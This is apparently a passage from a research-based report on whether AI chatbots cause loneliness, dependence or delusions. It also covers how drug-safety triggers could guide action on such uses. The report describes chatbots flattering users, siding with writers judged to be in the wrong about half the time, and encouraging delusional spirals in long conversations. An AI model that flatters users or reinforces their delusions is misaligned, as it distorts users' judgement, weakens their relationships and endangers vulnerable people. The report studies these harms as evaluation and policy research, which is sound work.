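|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 80 | 24 (30%) | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| Not lonely at the start | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| Everyone | 160 | 28 (17.5%) | 840 | 72 (8.6%) |

In this hypothetical example, heavy users become depressed twice as often as other people because more of them are lonely, and the chatbot has no effect. The difference disappears when lonely people are compared only with other lonely people, which is roughly what researchers do when they adjust for loneliness. But this adjustment depends on measuring loneliness accurately. If a questionnaire misclassifies a quarter of lonely people as not lonely, the "not lonely" group will show depression in 10% of heavy users and 6% of the rest, and the chatbot will again look harmful.

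The same bias can also make a chatbot look helpful. People may turn to one in the worst week after a divorce, and many would feel better a month later even if they had never used it.

| Design | What it does about the problem | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single survey | Compares people with similar friendships, age or health | Cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first |
| Repeated survey | Shows which changed first | A third event, such as a divorce, can increase both |
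| Chat logs | Show what the user and the chatbot wrote, in order | Usually no comparison group, and little about life outside the chat |
| Randomised trial | Makes groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured | Usually short, and nobody can ethically assign people to years of dependence |

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed ChatGPT conversations, surveyed users and ran a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the conversation analysis and the survey, and summarises the trial.

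#### Conversations and survey answers

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each an instruction telling a language model to look for one emotional sign. Five covered broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one of these detected its theme, narrower classifiers looked for details, such as whether the user had sought support or the chatbot had used a pet name like "sweetie". They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. They had checked each classifier on only a small set of examples, so the results are better for comparing groups than for judging individuals.

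They compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time spoken conversation, with "power users". Power users had ranked in the top 1,000 for messages sent in that mode on at least one day. The classifiers generally detected more emotional signs in power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share.

In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged the sign they were built to detect three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. This fits OpenAI's earlier warning about human-like voices, but people who want to talk about their feelings may choose to speak rather than type.

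The survey drew 4,076 replies in November 2024, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. The differences were small, and only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the people who talked to ChatGPT most, because people had to choose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

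#### The randomised trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an engaging one. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

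They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. If each of the three modes had about 327 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two of them. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) A large average effect of voice over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The result also weakens the suspicion that voice itself explains the emotional conversations on the platform, although the trial measured people's well-being, not how many emotional remarks they made.

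In every condition, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The heaviest users in the platform study also showed more signs of dependence and reported less contact with other people. Neither study randomised how much people used ChatGPT, so lonely people may have talked to it longer, or long conversations may have left less time for friends.

Phang and colleagues also report that voice was associated with better well-being once they adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment undoes part of the randomisation, so the result is not a fully randomised comparison. Suppose cheerful people talk to a voice chatbot for half an hour a day, but only lonely people type for that long. Comparing people who used the chatbot for half an hour would then compare cheerful voice users with lonely typists, and voice would appear to improve mood even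 if it had no effect.

The trial also lacked a group that did not use a chatbot, so it could not test whether using ChatGPT at all did harm. Participants sent and received a little over 300 messages each on average, or about 11 a day, while Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours in his conversation. A trial of this size would also miss rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional attachment, which would be one or two of the trial's 981 participants.

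### Flattery and the wish to come back

The best randomised evidence of harm concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by testing 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

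The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. The table shows the difference between flattery and criticism on a seven-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

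| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of having been right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

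The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. This gives reason to doubt that the reminders New York's law requires from companion chatbots will reduce the chatbots' influence on users. But the experiment concerned advice about quarrels, so the reminders might still help in other ways.

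"Dependence" in the paper's title means that after one exchange, people trusted the flattering adviser more and were more willing to return to it. The experiments did not show anyone giving up friends or losing sleep. They also included no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Still, the results suggest how reliance could grow. A user who feels less need to make up with his sister and is more inclined to consult the chatbot about her might eventually have fewer people to talk to, though testing that would take months.

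People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, much as users had seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, however, chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

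Both could be true. Loneliness might lead someone to a chatbot, which then makes the loneliness worse. But the broader measure, which is also more stable, supports only the finding that loneliness leads people to chatbots. The single question may have picked up passing moods, or its result may be due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that only 979 of the study's 2,149 participants completed all four rounds. If the people who became most isolated were more likely to drop out, the study could have underestimated the harm.

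The finding that disconnected people later turn to chatbots is direct evidence of confounding by indication, which makes even a large single survey hard to interpret. Gallup questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion. Those who had also reported more loneliness. But the researchers wrote that they could not tell whether loneliness led to AI use, AI use affected social life, or something else explained both (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

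In the survey, young people with no close friendships, online or in person, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Having so little support could easily make someone both lonely and glad of a chatbot.

Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 users of the companion service Character.AI and found poorer well-being among people with few social contacts who used it to make virtual friends (reported in PhillyVoice, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds*, 2026). People with few contacts might have had poor well-being anyway, so the finding doesn't establish the causal link that the headline suggests.

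Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors. The finding is only partly reassuring about ordinary use. Heavy use could make people lonely by becoming compulsive, and a model that includes compulsive use as a separate variable would then show little direct effect of time spent.

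### Chat logs from delusional spirals

The worst reported outcomes are too rare for most surveys and trials to capture. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied them through the chat records of 19 people, which contained about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Four people seemed to believe they had supernatural powers, three felt watched, and two felt they had to tell the authorities or the media about their discoveries, much as Brooks did.

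Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82. The shorter half therefore contained less than a tenth of all the messages. A company that checked a random sample of these people's conversations would see mostly short ones and could miss the few long ones where people spent most of their time.

Logs like these resemble the detailed case reports that drug safety staff value most. Unlike survey answers, they show the order of events within a conversation and how the chatbot responded to a strange idea. They can't be used to estimate the rate of harm because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, but it was also one of the most widely used models for much of that period, and the researchers could not identify the model nine participants used.

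A comparison group would make this evidence much stronger. Researchers could collect logs from people who used the same model just as heavily without becoming delusional, and check whether the chatbot encouraged them in the same way. If it did, the users' circumstances would probably explain more of the difference; otherwise, the case for blaming the chatbot's replies would be better.

### Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

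Some experiments have found benefits. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of a seminar by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, reports that he and his colleagues tested AI companions both at single points and over time. They found that the companions reduced loneliness more than other common technology did, and about as much as contact with a person. In another study, students who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, were less lonely and less socially anxious than a comparison group after one, three and five months. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* adds that the two groups had similar loneliness scores at the start, so an initial difference in loneliness cannot explain the gap.

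Other experiments found no benefit, or found harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control condition and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. With about 90 people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

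A much larger experiment, from the economic research network CESifo, followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half held personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but reported feeling lonelier, according to Fortune (2026). If the researchers divided people at random, this is the strongest evidence that regular personal conversation with a chatbot can make ordinary adults lonelier. It conflicts with the Replika result.

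Studies may disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different alternatives. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* presents a preregistered experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, the students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a short journal entry. Texting the chatbot did not reduce loneliness as much as texting a fellow student. A university could use that result to pair up its new students, but it is weaker evidence about people such as a housebound widower, who may have nobody else to talk to in the middle of the night.

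Timing probably matters too. Someone can feel better after each conversation and still become lonelier over a month, if the conversations take up evenings that would have gone to friends. But Replika users were still doing better after five months, so short-term relief followed by later harm is not the whole explanation. The studies also differed in the products used, the participants' ages and what people gave up to use the chatbot.

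The different types of study agree more on two other points. Most of the surveys and usage studies link companionship or heavy use with worse scores, although none can show whether the use worsened the scores or people with worse scores were more likely to use chatbots this way. How much people enjoy using a chatbot is also a poor guide to how it affects them. Cheng and colleagues found this for advice, and the French experiment found it for loneliness.

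### Whether reliance is an attachment or an addiction

A late 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that research had not demonstrated true attachment to chatbots or a distinct chatbot addiction. Both words have stricter meanings in psychology than in newspaper articles. Attachment usually means a lasting bond in which a person seeks someone out when frightened and is distressed by separation. Addiction involves losing control over a habit and continuing it despite harm.

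Users who grieved for a retired model showed something like separation distress, which is only one part of attachment. Likewise, a high score on a questionnaire about problematic use may reflect a few intense weeks that end without treatment. Calling every heavy user an addict would also label people who benefit, such as a carer who talks to a chatbot each night because she cannot leave the house.

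The review's conclusion does not show that heavy use is safe. Most of the trials lasted weeks and included few people with severe problems, so they were unlikely to demonstrate a disorder even if one exists. Emotional reliance can also do harm without being a disorder, for example by ending a friendship. For monitoring, asking about lost sleep, missed work and time with friends is therefore more useful than waiting for an agreed diagnosis.

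### Studies take longer than models last

OpenAI and MIT surveyed users in November 2024 and published the results fairly quickly, in March 2025. The sycophantic update came out the following month, so the results described a less sycophantic ChatGPT. Model changes are a bigger problem for year-long studies. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for only about six months, so a study that follows its users for 12 months will cover several models. Such a study can still reveal harm from features that most chatbots share, such as constant availability, but it cannot easily trace harm to one version.

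Publication adds further delay. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted their findings as a preprint in October 2025, more than five months before *Science* published them. By the time of publication, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, from ChatGPT. The published version added the experiment with human and AI labels, but the main results of the other two experiments stayed the same. In this case, a company or regulator relying on the preprint could have acted five months earlier and missed little, though not every preprint holds up so well.

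Researchers can test chatbots' behaviour faster by reusing old conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) turns transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 test cases. In each case, a newer model continues from a point in a conversation, and another model checks its reply for behaviours linked to such spirals. Chatbots current in August 2026 still showed these behaviours. The test needs no new volunteers, so a company could run it before every release. But the users were responding to an older chatbot and might have reacted differently to the new one. The test also doesn't show how often chatbots' replies harm anyone.

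AI companies could get faster evidence about people from the A/B tests they already run. OpenAI could ask volunteers in both groups about loneliness, sleep and time with friends at the start and three months later, while keeping each group on its assigned version. It would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of serious dependence from 0.15% to 0.30% of users. That is far more than a university can usually recruit, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

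## When a newly detected use should trigger action

A company that waits for a year-long study of a new use may retire the model before it gets the results. Medicines change far less, but drug regulators also have to decide before the evidence is complete. They rely partly on triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require someone to review a finding or act on it.

### How the European Medicines Agency handles a signal

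Suppose several reports link a new migraine drug to fainting. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out what happens next:

1. Staff validate the signal. They remove duplicate reports, check whether the fainting stopped when patients gave up the drug, and find out whether the leaflet already mentions it.
2. A national regulator or a member of the agency's safety committee has 30 days to confirm the signal. This means only that the full committee should look at it, not that the drug causes fainting.
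3. The committee ranks the signal by its possible effect on patients and sets a timetable.
4. If the committee needs more evidence, it asks the manufacturer for data and assesses them.
5. The committee recommends what to do.

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the manufacturer usually gets two months to supply data and the committee gets 60 days to assess them. With the 30 days for confirmation, the procedure takes about five months. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for only about six months, so a procedure of this length would have taken up most of that time.

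Urgent problems have a faster route. A manufacturer should tell regulators about a problem such as unexpected deaths in a study within three working days of recognising it as urgent. Regulators can also take protective measures before they finish an assessment.

Besides statistics, the type of condition reported can trigger action. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, and reports of these get special attention whatever the statistics show. A similar list for chatbots might include suicide and a first psychotic episode. Loneliness would not belong on it, because it is so common that a single report means little.

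Most potential signals lead only to a review. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. The committee took up 60 confirmed signals, 33 from the agency's staff and 27 from national regulators. The staff therefore contributed about one confirmed signal for every 36 potential signals they examined.

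| Outcome of the 60 signals by the end of 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New information for patients and doctors | 26 |
| Assessment still under way | 21 |
| Routine monitoring only | 12 |
| Formal review of the medicine (a referral) | 1 |

The committee can also ask for a new study, have the manufacturer write to doctors, or recommend urgent restrictions. The strongest action regulators can take is to suspend or revoke a drug's approval. Similarly, an AI company can watch a use more closely, change the model's replies, limit a feature or, in the extreme, withdraw the model.

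### RotaShield: acting on 15 reports

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The United States licensed it in August 1998. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. All the babies recovered, but eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel and a ninth had part of it removed.

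CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared the number of reports with the number expected by chance. Before the vaccine, 51 in every 100,000 babies in New York were hospitalized with intussusception each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. Counting one week after each dose gives about 28,800 years of observation, in which about 15 cases would occur anyway. Only 12 of the 15 reported babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose, so a rule that required more reports than expected would not have raised an alarm.

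The CDC nevertheless recommended postponing the vaccine. It knew that VAERS misses many cases, and two other sources suggested a higher risk after vaccination. In the week after a dose, cases occurred at a yearly rate of 314 per 100,000 babies at a northern Californian health insurer and 292 per 100,000 in Minnesota, compared with 45 per 100,000 among babies at the insurer who had never had the vaccine. These figures were uncertain because the Californian rate came from a single baby and the Minnesota rate from three. The 95% interval for the relative risk in California ran from 0.7 to 50.

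Most babies would also lose little protection if vaccination paused until November to wait for better data. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and the CDC expected more results within months.

The follow-up studies confirmed the harm. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, and the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 babies vaccinated. In October 1999 the US vaccine advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

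This was probably the right decision for the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 children a year and oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications. But worldwide, the virus killed an estimated 600,000 children a year. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that failing to test and use RotaShield further in poorer countries may have led to millions of deaths. That figure depends on the vaccine working well there and reaching the children who needed it, but even a small fraction of that many deaths would far outweigh the bowel blockages. Two later rotavirus vaccines also cause intussusception, in about 1 to 6 extra babies per 100,000. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the overall recommendations for using them stayed in place because the benefits were greater than this risk.

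Even proof of harm is therefore not enough to decide what to do. A chatbot that makes some users lonelier might still be worth keeping for people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to, perhaps with limits for those it harms.

### The antidepressant warnings: when the remedy may do harm

In October 2004 the FDA required antidepressant labels to carry its strongest warning, a "black box". Short trials in children and adolescents had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour about twice as often with the drugs as with a placebo. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% interval of 1.28 to 2.98. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

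Critics argue that the FDA's warning about antidepressants and suicide risk frightened doctors and families away from a treatment that prevents suicide. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* states that the warning led to fewer prescriptions and less suicidal thinking, but more completed suicides. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two patients with severe depression who refused the drugs, which may have put them at greater risk.

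*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) defends the FDA's warning. Much of the case against it rests on comparing national prescription totals with national suicide rates over time, but many other things affect both. The study of young Australians makes the same objection to an analysis that linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to more suicides.

The warning's defenders have the better evidence on one point, because randomised trials support the original finding, whereas the claim that the warning backfired rests mainly on trends and individual cases. But an accurate warning can still do more harm than good, and nobody can now measure this one's overall effect cleanly because the FDA warned the whole country at once, which left no comparison group.

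An AI company could avoid that mistake by first introducing a new safeguard for a random half of the users it would apply to. If people were dying, it would be wrong to withhold the safeguard from anyone, but for slower harms, what the company learns may justify a short delay.

### Deciding which uses come first

The European guideline ranks signals by severity, reversibility, the number of patients exposed, effects on vulnerable groups, and what patients would lose by stopping the drug. The table adapts this list to AI and adds growth in use, which matters more for a product that can reach millions of people in a day than for a drug.

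| Factor | What to ask | Emotional reliance as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad are the typical and the worst outcomes? | Lost sleep or friendships; at worst, psychosis or suicide |
| Number exposed | How many people use the system this way? | About 150,000 per 100 million weekly users show possible signs of attachment, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Growth | How many more will there be by the time a review ends? | Forum posts suggest growth from 2024, but OpenAI's estimate covers only one period |
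| Vulnerable users | Are the people affected less able to protect themselves? | Children, isolated people and people prone to delusions |
| Reversibility | Does the harm end when the use ends? | Sleep recovers quickly; a marriage may not |
| Strength of evidence | How likely is it that the use causes the harm? | Good for the effects of flattery on judgement, mixed for loneliness |

If the number of people exposed to a use doubles every four months, it will be 2.4 times as high by the end of a five-month review. A fast-growing use therefore deserves an earlier review, even if each user's risk is small.

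The strength of the evidence shows how likely a use is to be harmful, while the other five factors describe how much harm it would do if it were. If a company added all six as points, a gap in the data could offset a risk of suicide. It makes more sense to multiply the probability of harm by the amount of harm.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose analysts find that people have begun to use a chatbot for companionship all night, and nobody knows whether this harms them. The company could end conversations after an hour. If the use is harmful, this strong measure would avert 100 serious harms a week. But whether or not the use is harmful, the measure would also deprive people who benefit of comfort, a loss the company considers as bad as 20 serious harms a week.

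If *p* is the probability that the use is harmful, *B* the harm averted if it is, and *C* the cost, the measure pays on average when:

*p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*

For the strong measure, *C*/*B* is 20/100, so it is worth taking once the probability of harm exceeds 20%. A milder measure, such as suggesting a break, might avert only 20 harms a week and do the equivalent of 1 harm, so it is worth taking above 1/20, or 5%.

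| Probability that the use is harmful | Average net benefit of the mild measure | Average net benefit of the strong measure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | −17 | Neither |
| 10% | +1 | −10 | Mild |
| 22% | +3.4 | +2 | Mild |
| 40% | +7 | +20 | Strong |

At 22%, the strong measure is better than doing nothing but worse than the mild one. It becomes better than the mild one only above about 24%, where 100*p* − 20 exceeds 20*p* − 1. The company can therefore start with the mild step on weak evidence and collect more before considering the strong one. If a study takes ten weeks and the probability starts at 10%, suggesting breaks in the meantime prevents the equivalent of 10 serious harms on average, while cutting people off adds the equivalent of 100.

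The probability of harm used in this calculation is different from a *p*-value, the usual measure of statistical significance. For RotaShield, the Californian data on the week after vaccination gave a *p*-value of 0.11, which is not significant by most journals' standards. That does not mean the vaccine had an 11% or an 89% chance of being harmful. To estimate that chance, analysts would also have to consider the other studies, the likely mechanism and how often similar alarms had proved right, and they might reasonably disagree.

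The estimate of what users would lose depends even more on judgement. Suppose the hour limit deprives 2,000 people a week of comfort. If losing that comfort is a hundredth as bad as a serious harm, the total loss is equivalent to 20 serious harms a week. If it is a thousandth as bad, the total is 2, and the strong measure is worth taking at 2%. The company should therefore publish its weights and consult the people who would lose that comfort.

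The calculation also helps explain the two drug cases. Postponing RotaShield out of season did little harm, so the CDC could reasonably act on a few cases in babies. A warning label can do much more harm than such a seemingly mild measure suggests if it stops doctors from treating severe depression. Designers of chatbot safeguards could likewise underestimate the harm of a warning if they count only the inconvenience and not the people who stop seeking help because of it.

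### Triggers based on phases and on severity

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning a phase to each type of AI harm, much as health agencies used phases to guide decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic when case counts were unreliable.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
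| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

Early phases might call for closer monitoring, and later ones for mandatory reporting or audits. A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working.

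The researchers tested whether software could assign the phases from news reports alone. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The software assigned one phase to each month using the AI Incident Database and another using the state's collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. This gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. (The paper counts 85 months, although the dates it gives cover only 74.)

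The news-based database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although the state recorded at least one collision in every month. The state's records are also an imperfect benchmark. The mileage figures cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so outside those dates even the official phases depended on counts rather than rates.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts must interpret the counts. To show how, they read the news reports themselves. They left out Tesla's cars, which humans supervised, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These are plausible, but as the researchers acknowledge, they reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. The researchers also knew the industry's history and convened no independent panel. So although the test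 is good evidence that counts alone fail, it is much weaker evidence that experts would succeed.

Experts' declarations can also spread more widely than the evidence for them. A blog post by the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". If a panel declared that emotional reliance was in rapid expansion, it would attract similar attention, so it should publish its reasons and doubts with the label.

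To assign a phase to emotional reliance, a panel would need the number of serious harms per million hours of conversation, measured the same way over time. No company publishes that figure, so the panel could say that the harm occurs but not whether safeguards have reduced it.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, would trigger action by severity instead of the raw number of incidents. They weight each incident by how vulnerable the person is, using five traits:

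- how well the person understands what the AI system is
- how easily the person can stop using it
- whether the person is still learning a skill that the system performs
- how much damage the person's decisions could do
- how likely the system is to replace human company

One serious incident could trigger a review when hundreds of minor ones would not. "Detecting Unanticipated Uses of AI Systems: What Drug Safety Monitoring Can Teach" also proposes a separate baseline for each age group, because an average over all ages would hide differences between them. If adults begin to have longer conversations, they may have found the chatbot more useful, but the same change in teenagers could be a sign of dependence.

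This approach suits sudden, severe harms, and it resembles the European list of conditions that always get attention. But Williams and Scurrell give no numerical weights or thresholds, and they describe the five traits as untested hypotheses. A company would also need to know users' ages, and it cannot reliably tell who is isolated. Slow harms need counts as well, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend adding up many minor signals to detect such harms. A workable scheme would combine immediate review of any report on a short list of grave events with regular review of rates for everything else.

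### What OpenAI and other companies have done

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and described how it handles such risks. Staff define a problem, measure it, check their definitions with outside experts, change the model or the product, and measure again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors wrote model answers, rated replies or advised on the guidelines. ChatGPT now encourages people who prefer it to human company to keep up their real relationships.

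OpenAI changed the product as well as the model. It added reminders to take a break in long sessions, widened access to crisis helplines, and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. A reminder is a mild measure in the break-even calculation. Moving a conversation is a stronger measure, because a person attached to one model may find a different one answering at the worst moment.

The company published three results for emotional reliance.

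| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use that fell short of its guidelines (an estimate) | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automatic ratings of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations | The earlier GPT-5 | 97% met the guidelines, up from 50% |

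In the automatic test, failures fell from 50% to 3%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement. The two figures do not contradict each other because the comparisons start from different models. The clinicians' result is the more cautious guide because it does not rely on software to evaluate other software.

All three results measure what ChatGPT writes, not what happened to the people who read it. A reply can encourage a man to call his brother, but he may still spend the evening with the chatbot. OpenAI also warned that later measurements may not be comparable with these, so a trigger based on a trend could fail if the company changes its measurement method.

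Age measures can limit a strong restriction to the people who most need it. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced that it was building software to estimate whether a user is under 18. Character.AI went further that autumn and ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Such a ban is easier to justify for children than for adults, but it removes support from teenagers who were not being harmed, and its effectiveness depends on how accurate the age check is.

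The companion app Replika shows what can happen when a company does not limit a restriction in this way. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, and Replika's maker removed erotic role-play. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Some took the sudden refusal as a romantic rejection.

### What intervention costs users

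Boles describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two events, a change to Replika in 2023 and the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

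The sudden rise after each change makes it likely that the changes caused the distress. The posts do not show how many users felt it, and a word like "depressed" is not a diagnosis. The reaction was stronger among Replika's users, perhaps because the app is sold for intimate relationships.

Distress after a removal also doesn't prove that the removal was wrong, since people who quit smoking feel worse for a while too. But smoking harms nearly everyone who does it for long enough, whereas some people may rely on a chatbot for years and be better off. De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. The danger, in his view, is that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

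Users who lose an AI companion may also lose practical support. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Members reported less loneliness, better mental health and support at any hour. Many said they benefited overall and few described harm, although some admitted to emotional dependence. The relationships often began by accident, while the person was using the chatbot for something else.

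The sample is skewed toward happy accounts because it consists of popular posts on a forum that exists to support such relationships, and people who had left in distress would probably not appear in it. The posts are still good evidence of what users think they would lose under a restriction.

People may also object on principle that adults are entitled to choose friends, religions and hobbies that others think bad for them, and that a company treats them like children if it cuts off a conversation because it disapproves of a user's attachment to the chatbot. This objection is strongest against measures that override a choice, such as an hour limit that nobody can switch off. It is much weaker against making the chatbot flatter people less, because no user chose the flattery knowing what it did to their judgement. It hardly applies to someone in a delusion, who cannot weigh the risks at that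 moment.

Some of these harms are avoidable. A company could give several weeks' notice before it retires a model, let users export their conversations, and offer the old model for a limited period to those who ask. It could also let adults set their own limits before imposing any. If the old model is dangerous, as with the flattering update of April 2025, removing it quickly matters more than easing the transition for users.

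### Who should hold the trigger

A company can respond faster than anyone else, but it also profits when dependent users keep coming back. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite testers' unease because it gave more weight to the test results that favoured release.

Williams and Scurrell argue that developers cannot be trusted to evaluate themselves, and that slow harms are neglected most because dealing with them is easy to postpone and they are hard to trace to a cause. They call for evaluators who do not depend on the developer for money. They concede that outside evaluators can still fall under an industry's influence, and that audits can become paperwork that reassures people without protecting them.

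In European drug regulation, a safety committee recommends what action to take and publishes its recommendations, so the decision is not left to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must monitor their products and supply data on request. A pilot covering a limited list of substances suggests why regulators should also look for signals themselves. Between February 2018 and December 2025, manufacturers sent regulators 61 separate notices of signals under the pilot. Regulators found 13 of them valid and confirmed one. Companies could report signals in other ways, so these figures don't prove that they concealed any, but regulators would have learned very little if they had waited for these notices.

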